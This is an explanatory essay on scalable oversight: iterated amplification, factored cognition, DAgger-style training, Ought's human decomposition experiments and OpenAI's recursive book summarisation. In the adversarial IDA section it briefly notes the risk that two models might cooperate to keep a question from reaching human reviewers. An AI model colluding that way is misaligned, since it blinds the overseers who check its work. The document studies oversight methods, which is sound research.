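Saunders thinks the picture of Bob as an ordinary worker leaves out the design work that could make a large system safe. Wei Dai replied that the other two pictures lose one of amplification's attractions, that a system could learn sound reasoning from humans without researchers having to foresee every important problem. Saunders partly agreed. He had already written in his earlier post that low-bandwidth oversight is no longer really a way for AI to learn to reason from humans. Instead, humans work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI learns from that.

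This requires a lot of preparation. According to Saunders, the designers would need to know how to split tasks safely into tiny pieces and how to write explicit rules for settling philosophical questions, such as what makes a theory of rational decisions a good one. A high-bandwidth overseer could make at least some of these judgements as they arose. Christiano gave about even odds that amplification, if it worked well, would use a core of reasoning that people explicitly understood rather than a messy core learned from humans.

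### Work that no piece understands

Splitting a task can also hide its purpose from the overseers who carry it out. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes a hypothetical tree that has to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of overseers decides that more views would help. Another group has to increase views but doesn't know why, and it counts each view three times.

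In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) takes this further by comparing the overseers to the man in John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. The man speaks only English, but he produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules for handling the characters. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the man can't use it to order the food he likes. Yudkowsky argues that kind and honest overseers would be just as powerless to guide a system whose thoughts they didn't understand.

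He asks how people who know arithmetic, and could learn some algebra in a day, would together invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that has no simple everyday metaphor. As far as he can see, they could do it only by blindly running a program that understood the mathematics for them, and then their good intentions would not affect what the program did.

Christiano replied that danger comes from particular processes that search hard for the wrong thing. He therefore wants to start with overseers who don't run such processes, and combine them without creating any. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far people can split up intellectual work, and proposed finding simple tasks on which their predictions would differ.

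Yudkowsky's overseers are high-bandwidth, because each works for a whole day. If they saw only two words at a time, they would have even less chance of noticing what the tree was doing. Someone who checks the table in advance has a better chance, because each entry shows which subquestions will follow. They could reject an entry that passes "increase views" down the tree without saying what the views are for, if they recognised the danger. But harm that arises only from a combination of entries is harder to find, since a table of 10⁸ entries has 10¹⁶ ordered pairs.

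### What a complete check would buy

At Christiano's testing rate, checking a table of 10⁸ entries would take 500 person-years, and checking the impoverished overseer's billion questions would take 5,000. Checking every combination of three arbitrary words, or 10¹² possibilities, would take five million. A finite table therefore becomes too large to check in full near the bottom of Saunders's range, and for most of the range people could only test samples. A model could fill in the remaining entries, but people would then have to trust it on inputs that no one had looked at.

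When a complete check is feasible, it is worth more than any record of good answers to ordinary questions. If every answer on the list is right, the error rate is zero however often each question comes up. Some questions can even become thousands of times more common without causing errors, as long as all the questions stay on the list. A complete check is impossible with high-bandwidth oversight, because fifteen minutes of reading is about 3,000 words, and even six choices per word would allow more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. Designers have to rely on the tasks being similar enough to ones that people already do well, and on nobody finding a text that misleads the overseer.

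However, the people checking still need to know the right replies, and ordinary experience helps least with the strangest entries. Most adults can verify that a number is even, but far fewer could say whether a rule for combining two unseen meanings is good, and they would probably want to see it used on real sentences first. The check is therefore most convincing for arithmetic and other tasks with explicit rules, and least convincing for translation, recognising faces and understanding what people want, where splitting the task has already removed much of what made people good at it.

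Christiano tried meta-execution in a programming project and became more optimistic about it, though he was unsure whether it was practical. This is weak evidence for the method, because it depends on getting a hundred million entries right.

One suggestion in the discussion of Saunders's post is to combine both kinds of oversight. A high-bandwidth tree would produce the table, since it may be better at design than unaided humans, and people would check it. But an attack that corrupted the tree could end up in the table and corrupt the people checking it. A possible answer is to keep the tree small. A tree with 10¹⁵ nodes might be safe and still capable enough, even if one with 10²⁰ would probably fail.

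Saunders also sees high-bandwidth experiments as a way to learn about the low-bandwidth plan. If people can't solve hard problems by splitting them into fifteen-minute tasks, they won't be able to solve them with two-word tasks. If they can, someone still has to split each fifteen-minute task into two-word ones.

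## The 2018 experiment on five algorithmic tasks

Christiano and colleagues built the first working amplification system in 2018, for five algorithmic tasks with known solutions. It relied on training a model on the right mix of questions, whereas low-bandwidth oversight would have people check every possible input in advance. A short program split the questions in place of a person. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the work, explains that the researchers left using a real person for later because it would have introduced complications.

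### A decomposer that makes no mistakes

Each puzzle has a context, such as a network of 64 points, and a set of questions about it.

| Task | Example question | How the program splits it | Queries to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is card *x* after 45 identical shuffles? | Find where it is after 22, then after 22 more, then after one more | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of *x*? | Look up the definition of *x*, then evaluate the variables in it | 6,000 |
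| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing *x*? | Find a point on the way to the labelled point, then ask about that one | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from *x* to *y*? | Find the first stop, ask how far it is from there, and add one | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all entries matching 0\*\*1\*\* add up to? | Replace the first star with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

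The learner X is a neural network that reads the whole context and answers at once. Here H is the program, and H′ is the model that imitates it. Neither reads the whole context. They ask primitive questions about it, such as where one shuffle moves a card, and always receive the correct answer.

Amplification and distillation run at the same time here, and H′ and X together produce most of the answers that X trains on. As X improves, H′ receives replies that were not in its training data, so H has to keep supplying examples.

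X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a network trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to H, while the network trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of them. Realistic tasks would need many more queries, but Christiano and colleagues expect learning to split questions to remain much less demanding than learning to solve them.

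The program isn't subject to human misunderstanding or fatigue, so the experiment tested whether X could learn from a tree but not whether a person could answer the questions in the tree.

### Halving the exponent

Christiano and colleagues write σ for one shuffle and σ⁴⁵(*x*) for the place where *x* ends up after 45. The program uses the rule

$$\sigma^{45}(x) = \sigma\big(\sigma^{22}(\sigma^{22}(x))\big)$$

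so a question about 45 shuffles leads to two questions about 22. Those lead to questions about 11, then 5, then 2, and a question about 2 needs only primitive questions. The exponent roughly halves at each level, which means that anyone who knows the root question knows what lies below it.

The designers picked one of five size classes at random, and then an exponent within it. If they had drawn exponents from 2 to 63 with equal probability, more than half the training questions would have been about 32 shuffles or more, and very few about 2 or 3, although every large question depends on those small ones.

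| Exponents | Example below σ⁴⁵ | Share if all exponents are equally likely | Share in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32–63 | 45 (depth 0) | 52% | 20% |
| 16–31 | 22 (depth 1) | 26% | 20% |
| 8–15 | 11 (depth 2) | 13% | 20% |
| 4–7 | 5 (depth 3) | 6% | 20% |
| 2–3 | 2 (depth 4) | 3% | 20% |

This choice matches the mix of questions in the tree. Halving a random exponent between 32 and 63, and dropping any remainder, gives a random exponent between 16 and 31, and the same pattern holds at each level below. If the root comes from the top class, the training set is an equal mixture of the questions at all five depths. The density ratio is then never above 5, so an error rate of one in a thousand on the training questions guarantees an error rate of at most one in 200 at any depth. If all exponents were equally likely, the ratio at the bottom would be 31, and the guarantee there would be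 only about one in 32.

The uneven mix might still have worked, since 3% of tens of millions of questions is a lot of training data. Training only on exponents from 32 to 63 would have been much worse, because X would never have been trained on σ²². H′ would have combined X's bad replies into bad answers, and X would have learned those answers.

In wildcard search, X learned the task even though the training questions matched the subquestions only loosely. The designers chose the number of stars at random from one to six and then generated a random expression with that many. The program always fills in the first star, so three levels below a question with six stars, every expression has its three remaining stars at the end. If all expressions with the same number of stars were equally likely in training, only one in 120 training expressions would have had this form, which gives a density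 ratio of 120. For the other three tasks, the designers chose questions at random. They say they picked all five distributions so that every subquestion would be reasonably likely.

### Accuracy level by level

Christiano and colleagues also plot accuracy on permutation powering by recursion depth, counting up from the easiest questions. H′ and X together soon answered almost every question with an exponent of 2 or 3 correctly, and the larger ranges of exponents followed in order, up to the range from 32 to 63.

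At every level, X was less accurate than the combination of H′ and X that it was copying. That combination was slightly less accurate than X was one level lower, because it needed several correct replies at once. Accuracy also fell whenever the puzzles became larger. The puzzles started with 8 elements and grew towards 64, by one step each time X matched at least 85% of its training answers.

To see roughly how such losses could add up, suppose X makes a new copying error in 0.1% of cases at every level, and any wrong reply makes the answer above it wrong. Each question above the lowest class depends on two from the class below, so the error rates for the five classes would be about 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.7%, 1.5% and 3.1%. After ten levels, the error rate would be well over half. X can do better than this because it doesn't have to follow the decomposition it was trained on and may find its own method.

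### Why there is no formula for human questions

Outside toy problems, the designer has to make sure the training questions cover every subquestion. Christiano and colleagues add that the training distribution determines how the model divides its limited capacity, so including every imaginable question would leave less capacity for each one.

The designers could work out the subquestions for permutation powering on paper because they had written the rule that splits the questions. A person splitting questions follows no such rule, so nobody can calculate which subquestions a transit planner's question leads to. Even a correct list would go out of date during training, because overseers' follow-up questions depend on X's replies. A question about time preferences also has nothing like an exponent to place it in a size class.

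OpenAI's announcement describes training that starts with small subtasks people can do, such as judging whether one line in a log file is suspicious, and then moves to larger ones. This order works if somebody can list the small subtasks first. Otherwise, the practical way to find out which questions appear in a tree is to run it and record them.

### Training on the questions the system asks

Robotics researchers had already met this problem. A program that learns to drive by copying an expert trains only on situations the expert gets into. One mistake can put it in a situation the expert never faced, where it is likely to make another.

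Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compare two guarantees for a task with *T* steps. If the program errs with probability ε in the situations an expert meets, its extra cost can be as high as

$$T^2\varepsilon$$

because an early mistake can spoil all the steps that follow. If it errs with probability ε in the situations it meets itself, the extra cost is at most

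$$uT\varepsilon$$

where *u* is the most that a single wrong move can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the first limit is 10 and the second is 0.1*u*. The improvement depends on recovery. If one wrong move can ruin the rest of the task even for the expert, *u* may be as large as *T*, and nothing is gained.

Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), trains a program on the expert's examples and lets it act. The expert then says what they would have done in each situation the program reached. DAgger adds those answers to the earlier examples, trains a new program on the whole set, and repeats.

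In a racing game, a program trained to copy a human driver kept falling off the track no matter how many laps it was trained on, because the laps were nearly identical and included no recoveries. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In a Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so the program imitating it got stuck whenever it ended up right against one. DAgger collected examples of that situation.

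The advantage is smaller than researchers once thought. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that ordinary copying can also achieve linear growth if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the learner can represent the expert exactly, uses one shared rule for every step, and trains with a suitable measure of error. But copying needs records of the expert doing the whole task. For amplification, those would be complete trees of human answers, which the method is designed to avoid collecting.

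### When the steps form a tree

Applying DAgger to amplification would mean taking users' questions, running the tree, adding the subquestions to the training set, and repeating with the improved model. Errors spread differently in a tree, though, because each question has few ancestors even when the tree has many steps.

The earlier tree has three subquestions per node and ten levels. If each overseer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of blundering on a familiar question, and deep questions are as familiar as shallow ones, the tree contains 0.9 blunders on average. If a blunder instead makes every question below it unfamiliar, and all of those go wrong too, about 9 nodes go wrong. The increase is only tenfold because a node at the bottom has just ten ancestors whose blunders could affect it. A chain of 88,573 steps could produce a far larger increase.

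But bad replies also pass up the tree. If an overseer reads one reply before choosing the next subquestion, a mistake in the first branch can affect the second. In the worst case, the tree behaves like one long chain, and about 30,000 nodes go wrong.

Recovery then depends on whether the overseer above can recognise a bad reply. In shortest path, the program can check that the suggested first stop is next to the starting point, and it discards the suggestion if not. In permutation powering, the program cannot detect that σ²²(*x*) is wrong, so the error goes into the answer.

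### Sending people the subquestions a model gets wrong

A large tree generates too many questions for people to answer them all. A 2019 proposal, *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA*, uses a second model, the adversary, to choose which ones people answer. (IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification.) The adversary learns to predict how good the main model's answer to a question will be.

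When a question splits into two subquestions, the adversary scores the model's answer to each. The procedure usually accepts the better answer and splits the other subquestion further, but it sometimes randomly explores the one with the better score instead. Human effort therefore goes mainly to the branches where the model seems weakest. A commenter suggested letting the procedure explore neither, one or both subquestions, depending on the adversary's confidence.

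The adversary could also help someone inspect a finished tree. If it always pointed to the subquestion containing the error, a reviewer could follow one branch down instead of reading every node, so a binary tree with a million nodes would take about 20 steps. The proposal includes no experiment, and it lists a risk that the two models might cooperate to keep a particular question from reaching a person.

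The procedure can also miss errors without any cooperation, because the adversary judges the model against the answers that people and the tree supply. If people consistently get a kind of question wrong and the model copies them, the adversary will predict a good answer, and the procedure is unlikely to examine such questions further.

### The teacher can be out of practice too

Both DAgger and adversarial IDA improve the model's coverage by training it on examples of the questions it will face. Neither makes people more reliable on those questions, and success in DAgger's guarantee is measured by agreement with the expert or against the expert's performance. With both methods, people may also have to answer questions about stranger situations than they would otherwise meet.

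In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) tried DAgger with ten students who taught a robot arm to separate one object from a pile. Robots trained entirely on the students' own demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time. When the students instead watched videos of the robot's attempts and marked what it should have done, the robots succeeded about 40% of the time.

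Some of those attempts had put the robot in awkward positions that needed complicated corrections. But five of the students also tried to mark the right movements for demonstrations they had just given, and their marks often differed from what they had done (the correlation was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for forward movement). So part of the problem was judging isolated moments from a video, even in familiar situations. This was a small pilot study of steering, and it can't show how people would answer questions in words. Finding that out needs experiments with real people.

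Language models now learn in a similar way through on-policy distillation, in which a small student model writes its own solution while a teacher model guides it. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace the idea to DAgger and stress that a good teacher can become unreliable after the student makes a mistake.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, gave competition mathematics problems to the teacher model Qwen3-4B. It solved 61% from scratch but only 29% when it had to continue from halfway through a student's attempt. They didn't test the model on its own half-finished attempts, so some of the drop may come from continuing any partial solution, whoever wrote it. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, made that comparison with another teacher, which stayed much more confident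 when continuing its own work than a student's.

*Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting conflict. The student needs practice with its own mistakes, but the teacher guides best where there are few. The paper's method tolerates small mistakes. When the student strays too far, the method returns to the last sound step and lets the teacher continue from there.

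Zhang and colleagues instead trained the teacher on students' half-finished attempts, which raised its accuracy at the halfway point from 29% to 50%. They could do this because they had the correct final answers on which to base its rewards. An overseer deep in an amplification tree could practise the same way on arithmetic, but many of the questions amplification is meant to answer have no known answers.

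## Ought's trees of people working for fifteen minutes each

The 2018 experiment used a program to split the questions, so it couldn't show how people would cope. Ought studied people instead, without training a model on their answers. In its factored cognition project, it asked whether a group can solve a hard problem when each member does a small piece and, as Ought (2018) put it in a July progress report, doesn't know the big picture. In ordinary teamwork, by contrast, people who design a car's brakes know that they are working on a car.

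### What a worker sees

Each worker gets a workspace, a page with one question and room for notes. They can reply or ask subquestions, and each subquestion opens a new workspace for someone else. The only other part of the tree they see is the replies to their subquestions. Each worker has about 15 minutes, so that nobody builds up an understanding of the problem that isn't written down. A model could then learn from the records, because they contain everything the worker relied on.

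In Ought's design, each workspace also has a budget of calls to further workers. Someone with 100 calls might allot 60 to one subquestion and 30 to another. If the first needs only 20, the unused 40 return to that person's budget.

If a worker's clock keeps running while they wait for replies, the whole tree has to finish within 15 minutes, but if the clock stops, the worker gets extra time to think. Ought preferred to give the workspace to a new person whenever a reply arrives. Several people may therefore work on one node in turn, and the person who writes the answer may not be the one who chose the subquestions.

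Workers can also pass on material they haven't read, using pointers as in meta-execution.

Ought also worried that every worker might act sensibly on what they saw while the whole tree went wrong without anyone being able to notice. It proposed a command that turns the tree into a document for other workers to examine. The same command could show workers the questions above their own, so that someone asked for a distance could find out whether to give it in miles. But Ought expected that examining a large tree in small pieces would probably be as hard as solving any other large problem that way.

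### What the questions turn into

Ought's examples from 2018 start with arithmetic and rough estimates, which look like ordinary questions. Others ask workers to apply an instruction to every item of a list, or to work out a sentence's meaning from the meanings of its parts. In an invented example, both kinds of task might arise when a lawyer wants to know whether any two of 30 witness statements contradict each other.

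| Depth | Question | What the worker knows without opening anything |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Do any two statements in [file] contradict each other? | The purpose of the whole task |
| 1 | Apply [instruction] to each item in [list] | That there is an instruction and a list |
| 2 | Apply [instruction] to [item] | That there is an instruction and an item |
| 3 | One sentence means [x] and another means [y]. Can both be true? | That somebody is comparing two sentences |

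The list at depth one contains 435 pairs of statements, though the worker doesn't need to know that. They ask one person to deal with the first item and another to handle the rest of the list, wording the second request the same way as the question they received. If everyone does this, the last pair comes up more than 430 levels down. If everyone halves the list instead, every pair comes up by about the tenth level.

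Either way, nearly all the depth comes from repeating one question. A worker who hasn't opened the list would do the same thing for any list, so Ought could store that step once and reuse it.

Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, tested this kind of reuse on the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation. He answered the question "What does [expression] evaluate to?" for two tiny expressions, and the system stored every step. According to Ought's December progress report (2018), the system could then evaluate all later expressions without help, including ones that loop forever. Even an endless computation raised no new kinds of question. Among Ought's trials, this is the clearest case of questions that stopped drifting, but it comes from a formal language with a handful of rules.

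The question at depth three is harder. Any adult can see that "The bus was empty when it stopped" conflicts with "I was asleep on the back seat when it stopped." But Ought wanted methods that would also work for a language none of the workers knew, so the workers were meant to rely little on their own understanding of language. They would work out what a sentence means from the meanings of all possible pairs of its sub-phrases. To compare two sentences, someone would have to ask what must be the case for each to be true, then check whether those conditions conflict.

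Ought acknowledged that finding a correct way to split such a task is much harder than doing it. It compared the plan to early AI research, which tried to write down knowledge as explicit rules and failed. Ought's main advantage over that research was that it could accept methods far too slow to run, because a trained model would eventually imitate the result.

Both kinds of question are strange, but a tester can easily check whether someone has split a list correctly. To check a rule for combining meanings, the tester would have to try it on many real sentences and understand those sentences in the ordinary way.

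### Ninety seconds per question

By July 2018, Ought had run only informal trials in which one person filled every workspace. That person couldn't forget the root question, so the trials didn't show how much harder the work is for people who don't know it.

At the end of the year, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions with seven to ten people in each. Participants came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six of the sessions, they answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. They generally had 90 seconds per workspace rather than 15 minutes.

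The participants solved only a few of the problems they tried. One person needs 5 to 10 minutes for such a question, but Ought found that a group working this way needs at least one or two hours. Ought mainly blamed the shortage of time and thought the participants could learn to answer these questions reliably. The 90-second limit had made people frantic, so Ought planned to replace it with a limit on how much they could read and write, such as 400 characters.

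The workers were also unusually well prepared. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who ran Ought, confirmed that participants in the early experiments knew the research behind the experiments. Participants in the SAT sessions could also discuss strategy in a chat, so they were less isolated than the design intended.

To save time, Ought introduced "oracles", people with full background information and no budget limit. They answer subquestions directly when working through the tree below would reveal little about whether decomposition works. This is a sensible use of volunteers, but it means the deeper questions in that part of the tree are never asked. If the aim is to find out what deep questions look like, cutting those branches is a mistake unless somebody already knows what they contain.

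### Forty-one programmers and one bug

Ought also had people work in a chain instead of a tree. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes 103 volunteers working on 40 puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need mathematics and programming. Each volunteer had ten minutes with the notes and code that earlier volunteers had left. Together they solved four of the puzzles.

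A shortage of players may explain much of this. Ought had counted 281 attempts by the end of 2018, or about seven attempts and 70 minutes per puzzle. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes, and they expected the relay to be much slower. They also had no rigorous comparison with people working alone, and Ought noted that some players couldn't have solved the puzzles in any format.

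If anything, late players had too much context. One recalls opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and says that on a few puzzles, reading what others had tried took the whole ten minutes. This player made the most progress when someone had left a task that didn't require understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

The longest chain had 41 players. They made substantial progress, but one line of the code mishandled the first digit of each number, and the error was still there when the last player finished. Goldhaber and Evans thought the problem was too large for anyone to have much chance of finding the bug in ten minutes. Every player could see the original puzzle and the faulty line, whereas a worker in a tree who receives the result of such an error may see only a wrong number in a reply.

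Better notes don't always help. Goldhaber and Evans discuss a study in which people took turns improving a tool. Those who received a predecessor's theory of how the tool worked could do worse, and the study's researchers suspected that the theory made them stop experimenting too soon.

Goldhaber concluded that he couldn't tell whether the puzzles, the teams or the software had caused the failures. Whatever the cause, the relay is weak evidence about deep questions, because the question never changed. After forty handovers, people had longer notes to read but didn't face an unfamiliar subject.

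### Judges who can't read the review

In March 2019, Ought switched from asking people to build answers to asking them to judge answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that interesting tasks had needed extremely large trees, and that checking an answer is often easier than finding one.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters, or about 110 words. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer and the other tried to convince the judge of a false one. Neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions, and for each question a different judge had to decide which expert's reply was honest. Eventually a judge had to choose without asking further questions.

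By October, Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. Participants made careless mistakes, and many of their methods suited only album reviews. Christiano and Saunders suggested a more general method, in which the judge always asks the experts for a procedure for choosing between the two answers and then follows it. This would put nearly the same question beneath every root question, whether about an album or a transit system. Ought thought none of the methods was sufficient on its own.

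These trees also became too large. In one, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without producing an answer. It contained only 42 subquestions, which would fill just two levels if every judge asked the full six (6 at depth one and 36 at depth two). A tree can therefore run out of workers before it gets deep.

Ought then let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, with each giving way to the other on the rest. It also decided to have its own staff design the methods and to start testing with one-level trees.

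### Forty-nine arguments about films

The last of these experiments has the clearest figures. For *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) asked each expert to read a film review and make a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotes. Another expert added quotes that counted against the subclaims.

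Each judge then saw one step, either the root claim with its subclaims or a single subclaim with its quotes. Judges who saw the root claim had to say how likely it was if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and one failed step was enough to reject the whole argument.

Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the root claim were at chance. With the full two-level arguments, the result depended on how Ought combined the judgments:

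| Rule for passing a step | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the lowest rating must exceed 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |
| The rating a quarter of the way up must exceed 50% | 12 of 24 | 9 of 25 |

The stricter rule looks promising, but Ought chose it after seeing the data. The looser rule gets 21 of the 49 claims wrong, compared with about 24 or 25 for a coin toss. Arguments with one level, where quotes supported the root claim directly, did not do clearly worse than arguments with two.

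Missing context caused some of the errors. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotes called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which suggests teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Other parts of the review made this clear (one of the group had finished college), but nobody could fit them into a 200-character rebuttal.

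Other errors came from steps that were still too complicated. One claim said a reviewer was glad that a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Judges overlooked that the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. They made this mistake at the top of the tree, in the step from subclaims to root claim.

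Ought attributed eight of the nine false claims that passed the looser rule at least partly to judges overlooking missing evidence, and eight at least partly to complicated steps. It attributed eight of the twelve true claims that failed to mistakes by the experts who built the arguments. Six of the twelve had evidence too indirect for a small tree, as when a whole paragraph of a review gives the impression that a film is good without ever saying so.

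Ought hopes that deeper trees will help with indirect evidence, but they would also have more steps that could fail. The 49 arguments had 4.2 steps on average. Under the stricter rule, true claims passed 42% of the time, which means each step passed about 81% of the time if the steps are independent. Adding one more level with the same branching would bring the total to about 14 steps, and about 5% of true claims would pass. Keeping the overall rate at 42% would require each step to pass 94% of the time. Smaller steps might achieve that, since they should be easier to judge.

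The judges also tended to believe claims, and gave most steps an average rating above 50% even when the claim was false. Averaging ratings from more people would not remove this shared bias, which is why Ought did better by paying attention to the lowest ratings.

Ought's employees had chosen claims that suited two-level arguments, so the figures may not apply to other claims.

### When a word changes on the way down

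The "rich kids" example involves a single step. A commenter on Saunders's three pictures of HCH worried about something like a game of Chinese whispers, in which each worker understands a word slightly differently and the differences add up. If each handover kept the intended meaning 95% of the time and nobody corrected the errors, about 60% of questions would still have their intended meaning after ten levels.

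Saunders replied that an overseer's manual could prevent this by giving definitions and examples. People writing a lookup table could agree on meanings among themselves. This should work well for terms that people know are troublesome, such as "contradict" in the witness example. But "kids" is so ordinary that nobody would think to define it, and the judges who misread it had no reason to consult a manual. They needed the rest of the review, which they didn't have.

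HCH avoids part of the problem because every node is the same person. But that person can still read "kids" differently depending on whether the word appears with a story about a school or one about a trust fund.

Ought's film experiment shows that people disagree widely about the same step. Ought suspected that its instructions were unclear, which supports Saunders's reply. But the experiment measured disagreement between people who saw the same question, while the objection is about a question that changes as it passes from one person to the next. To test that, someone could ask the worker at each level to explain a word from the root question, and compare the explanations.

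### How deep people have gone

The film arguments stopped at depth two, which is shallower than the question about time preferences in the transit tree. The relay went through 41 people, but they didn't split the problem into subquestions. These experiments show that isolated people struggle even near the root, when they know the subject is an album or a film, but not whether the questions at depth ten are any stranger or harder.

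The amount of labor required is a large part of the reason. At 15 minutes per workspace, the tree of 88,573 nodes would take about 22,000 hours, or 11 years of full-time work for one person. Ought's seven one-hour sessions in 2018 took about 50 hours of people's time in total.

Following a single branch takes much less work. Ten people could follow one line of subquestions down to depth ten in two and a half hours, if oracles answered the other subquestions along the way. Ought had tools for following one branch and for using oracles, but its experts picked the branch they found most interesting. To learn what typical questions at that depth look like, someone would have to pick the branch at random.

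## People judging book summaries and critiques of critiques

Ought's trees ran short of workers within a level or two. One way to build deeper trees is to have a model do the work at every node while people judge a sample of it. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) did this at OpenAI with whole novels. It used versions of GPT-3, so the quality of the summaries is weak evidence about current models. But the people judging them had to assess summaries of text they hadn't read, a problem that comes up in any amplification tree.

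### A novel in 200 passages

A program cuts the book into passages of about 450 words, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins 10 to 13 of these summaries end to end, and the model summarises the result. This goes on until only one summary is left. A typical novel produces a tree of roughly this shape:

| Depth | Number of nodes | What the model or the labeller reads |
|---|---|---|
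| 3 | 200 | A passage from the book |
| 2 | 20 | 10 to 13 summaries of passages |
| 1 | 3 | Up to 8 summaries from depth 2 |
| 0 | 1 | The summaries from depth 1 |

Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* describes a smaller tree, made from *Romeo and Juliet*. The play has 25,433 words, its 72 section summaries total 5,809, the 7 summaries of those total 692, and the final summary has 116.

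Here the program always splits the text in the same way, so nobody chooses subquestions. The question at every node is how to summarise the text in front of you. Unlike Ought's workers, whoever answers it can see earlier summaries from the same depth, as many as fit, and so has some idea of the story so far.

### What the labellers did

OpenAI paid trained labellers by the hour to write summaries for the model to imitate and to pick the better of two summaries the model had written. Wu and colleagues trained a second model to predict the labellers' choices, then trained the first model to write summaries that the second would score highly.

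Labellers took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage from a book, 4 minutes to write a summary of it and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. They took more than 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it.

Labelling started with the first 10 to 13 passages of each book. Once the model handled those reasonably well, labellers also judged the first summary of summaries, and later nodes from anywhere in the tree. In this last stage, the researchers picked a depth at random and then a node at that depth, much as every size class had an equal share in the 2018 experiment. Passages from the book make up about nine tenths of the tree, but only about a third of the tasks the model then practised on. Compared with the best model from the previous stage, the best model from this stage wrote better summaries near the root but worse ones at the bottom.

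Before a labeller could judge a node above the bottom, the best available model had to write all the summaries below it. Each round of training changed how the model wrote, so at the upper nodes it kept receiving text unlike what it had trained on, which is the problem DAgger addresses. Wu and colleagues say this was worst near the root, though they didn't measure it systematically. They dealt with it mainly by working upwards from the bottom. More training on passages alone usually improved the summaries one level up as well.

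### Strange at the top, ordinary at the bottom

In the book tree, the labeller's task gets stranger closer to the root, whereas in the transit tree the questions get stranger further from it. A labeller at the bottom of the book tree reads a page of a novel, which is a familiar thing to do. A labeller at the root reads a few paragraphs that a model wrote by summarizing its own earlier summaries, often with characters mixed up and no clear storyline.

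This helps with testing, because nearly all the nodes involve ordinary reading. But a misjudgement at the root directly affects the final summary, while a misjudged passage may not affect it at all.

Most amplification trees probably have some of this strangeness too, because an overseer who combines replies reads material that other nodes have produced. Those replies can drift even when the questions don't. The density ratio covers only questions, so it doesn't show when an overseer has to answer a common question from garbled replies.

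In the book experiment, labellers agreed with one another less often when they found the summaries they worked from less coherent, and those summaries got worse towards the root. Wu and colleagues mention this as one possible reason for their trouble training near the root, but they give no figures. The lower agreement is some evidence that less coherent summaries make people less reliable, but agreement is only a rough sign of accuracy, because people can share a mistake.

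Even a labeller who made no mistakes could make the book summary worse, because labellers had to judge each summary only against the text the model had received. Above the bottom level, that text consisted of other summaries. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the main character for "their hand". The rest of the chapter makes clear that this means a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. A labeller one level up can't tell that this is wrong. If one summary includes the proposal and another leaves it out, a careful labeller should prefer the first, because a proposal is a major event.

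The same applies to omissions. A clue in a mystery novel may look too trivial to include in the summary of its passage, and then nobody higher in the tree can notice that it is missing. Resentment that builds through small details in many chapters can disappear from the summaries completely, even though it may be what the book is about.

Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labellers consult the original text when a summary looked confusing or contradictory. They decided against it because the model could read only about 1,500 words at once, and because consulting the text would have complicated the software and made the labellers' work harder.

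### Ratings from people who had read the book

The researchers evaluated whole-book summaries using the 40 most popular books of 2020 according to Goodreads. None had been available when GPT-3 was trained. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and then rated the model's summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7.

In OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), the best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. The paper describes a 6 as similar to the average summary written by a person. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. Labellers complained that the model confused characters and missed the point of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned that he had been president.

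Whole-book summaries also got lower ratings than the summaries at any single kind of node. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate up the tree, but the raters' knowledge probably matters too. Someone who has read the book can notice a missing clue or a proposal that never happened, while someone judging a single node can't. The ratings inside the tree were therefore bound to look too favourable.

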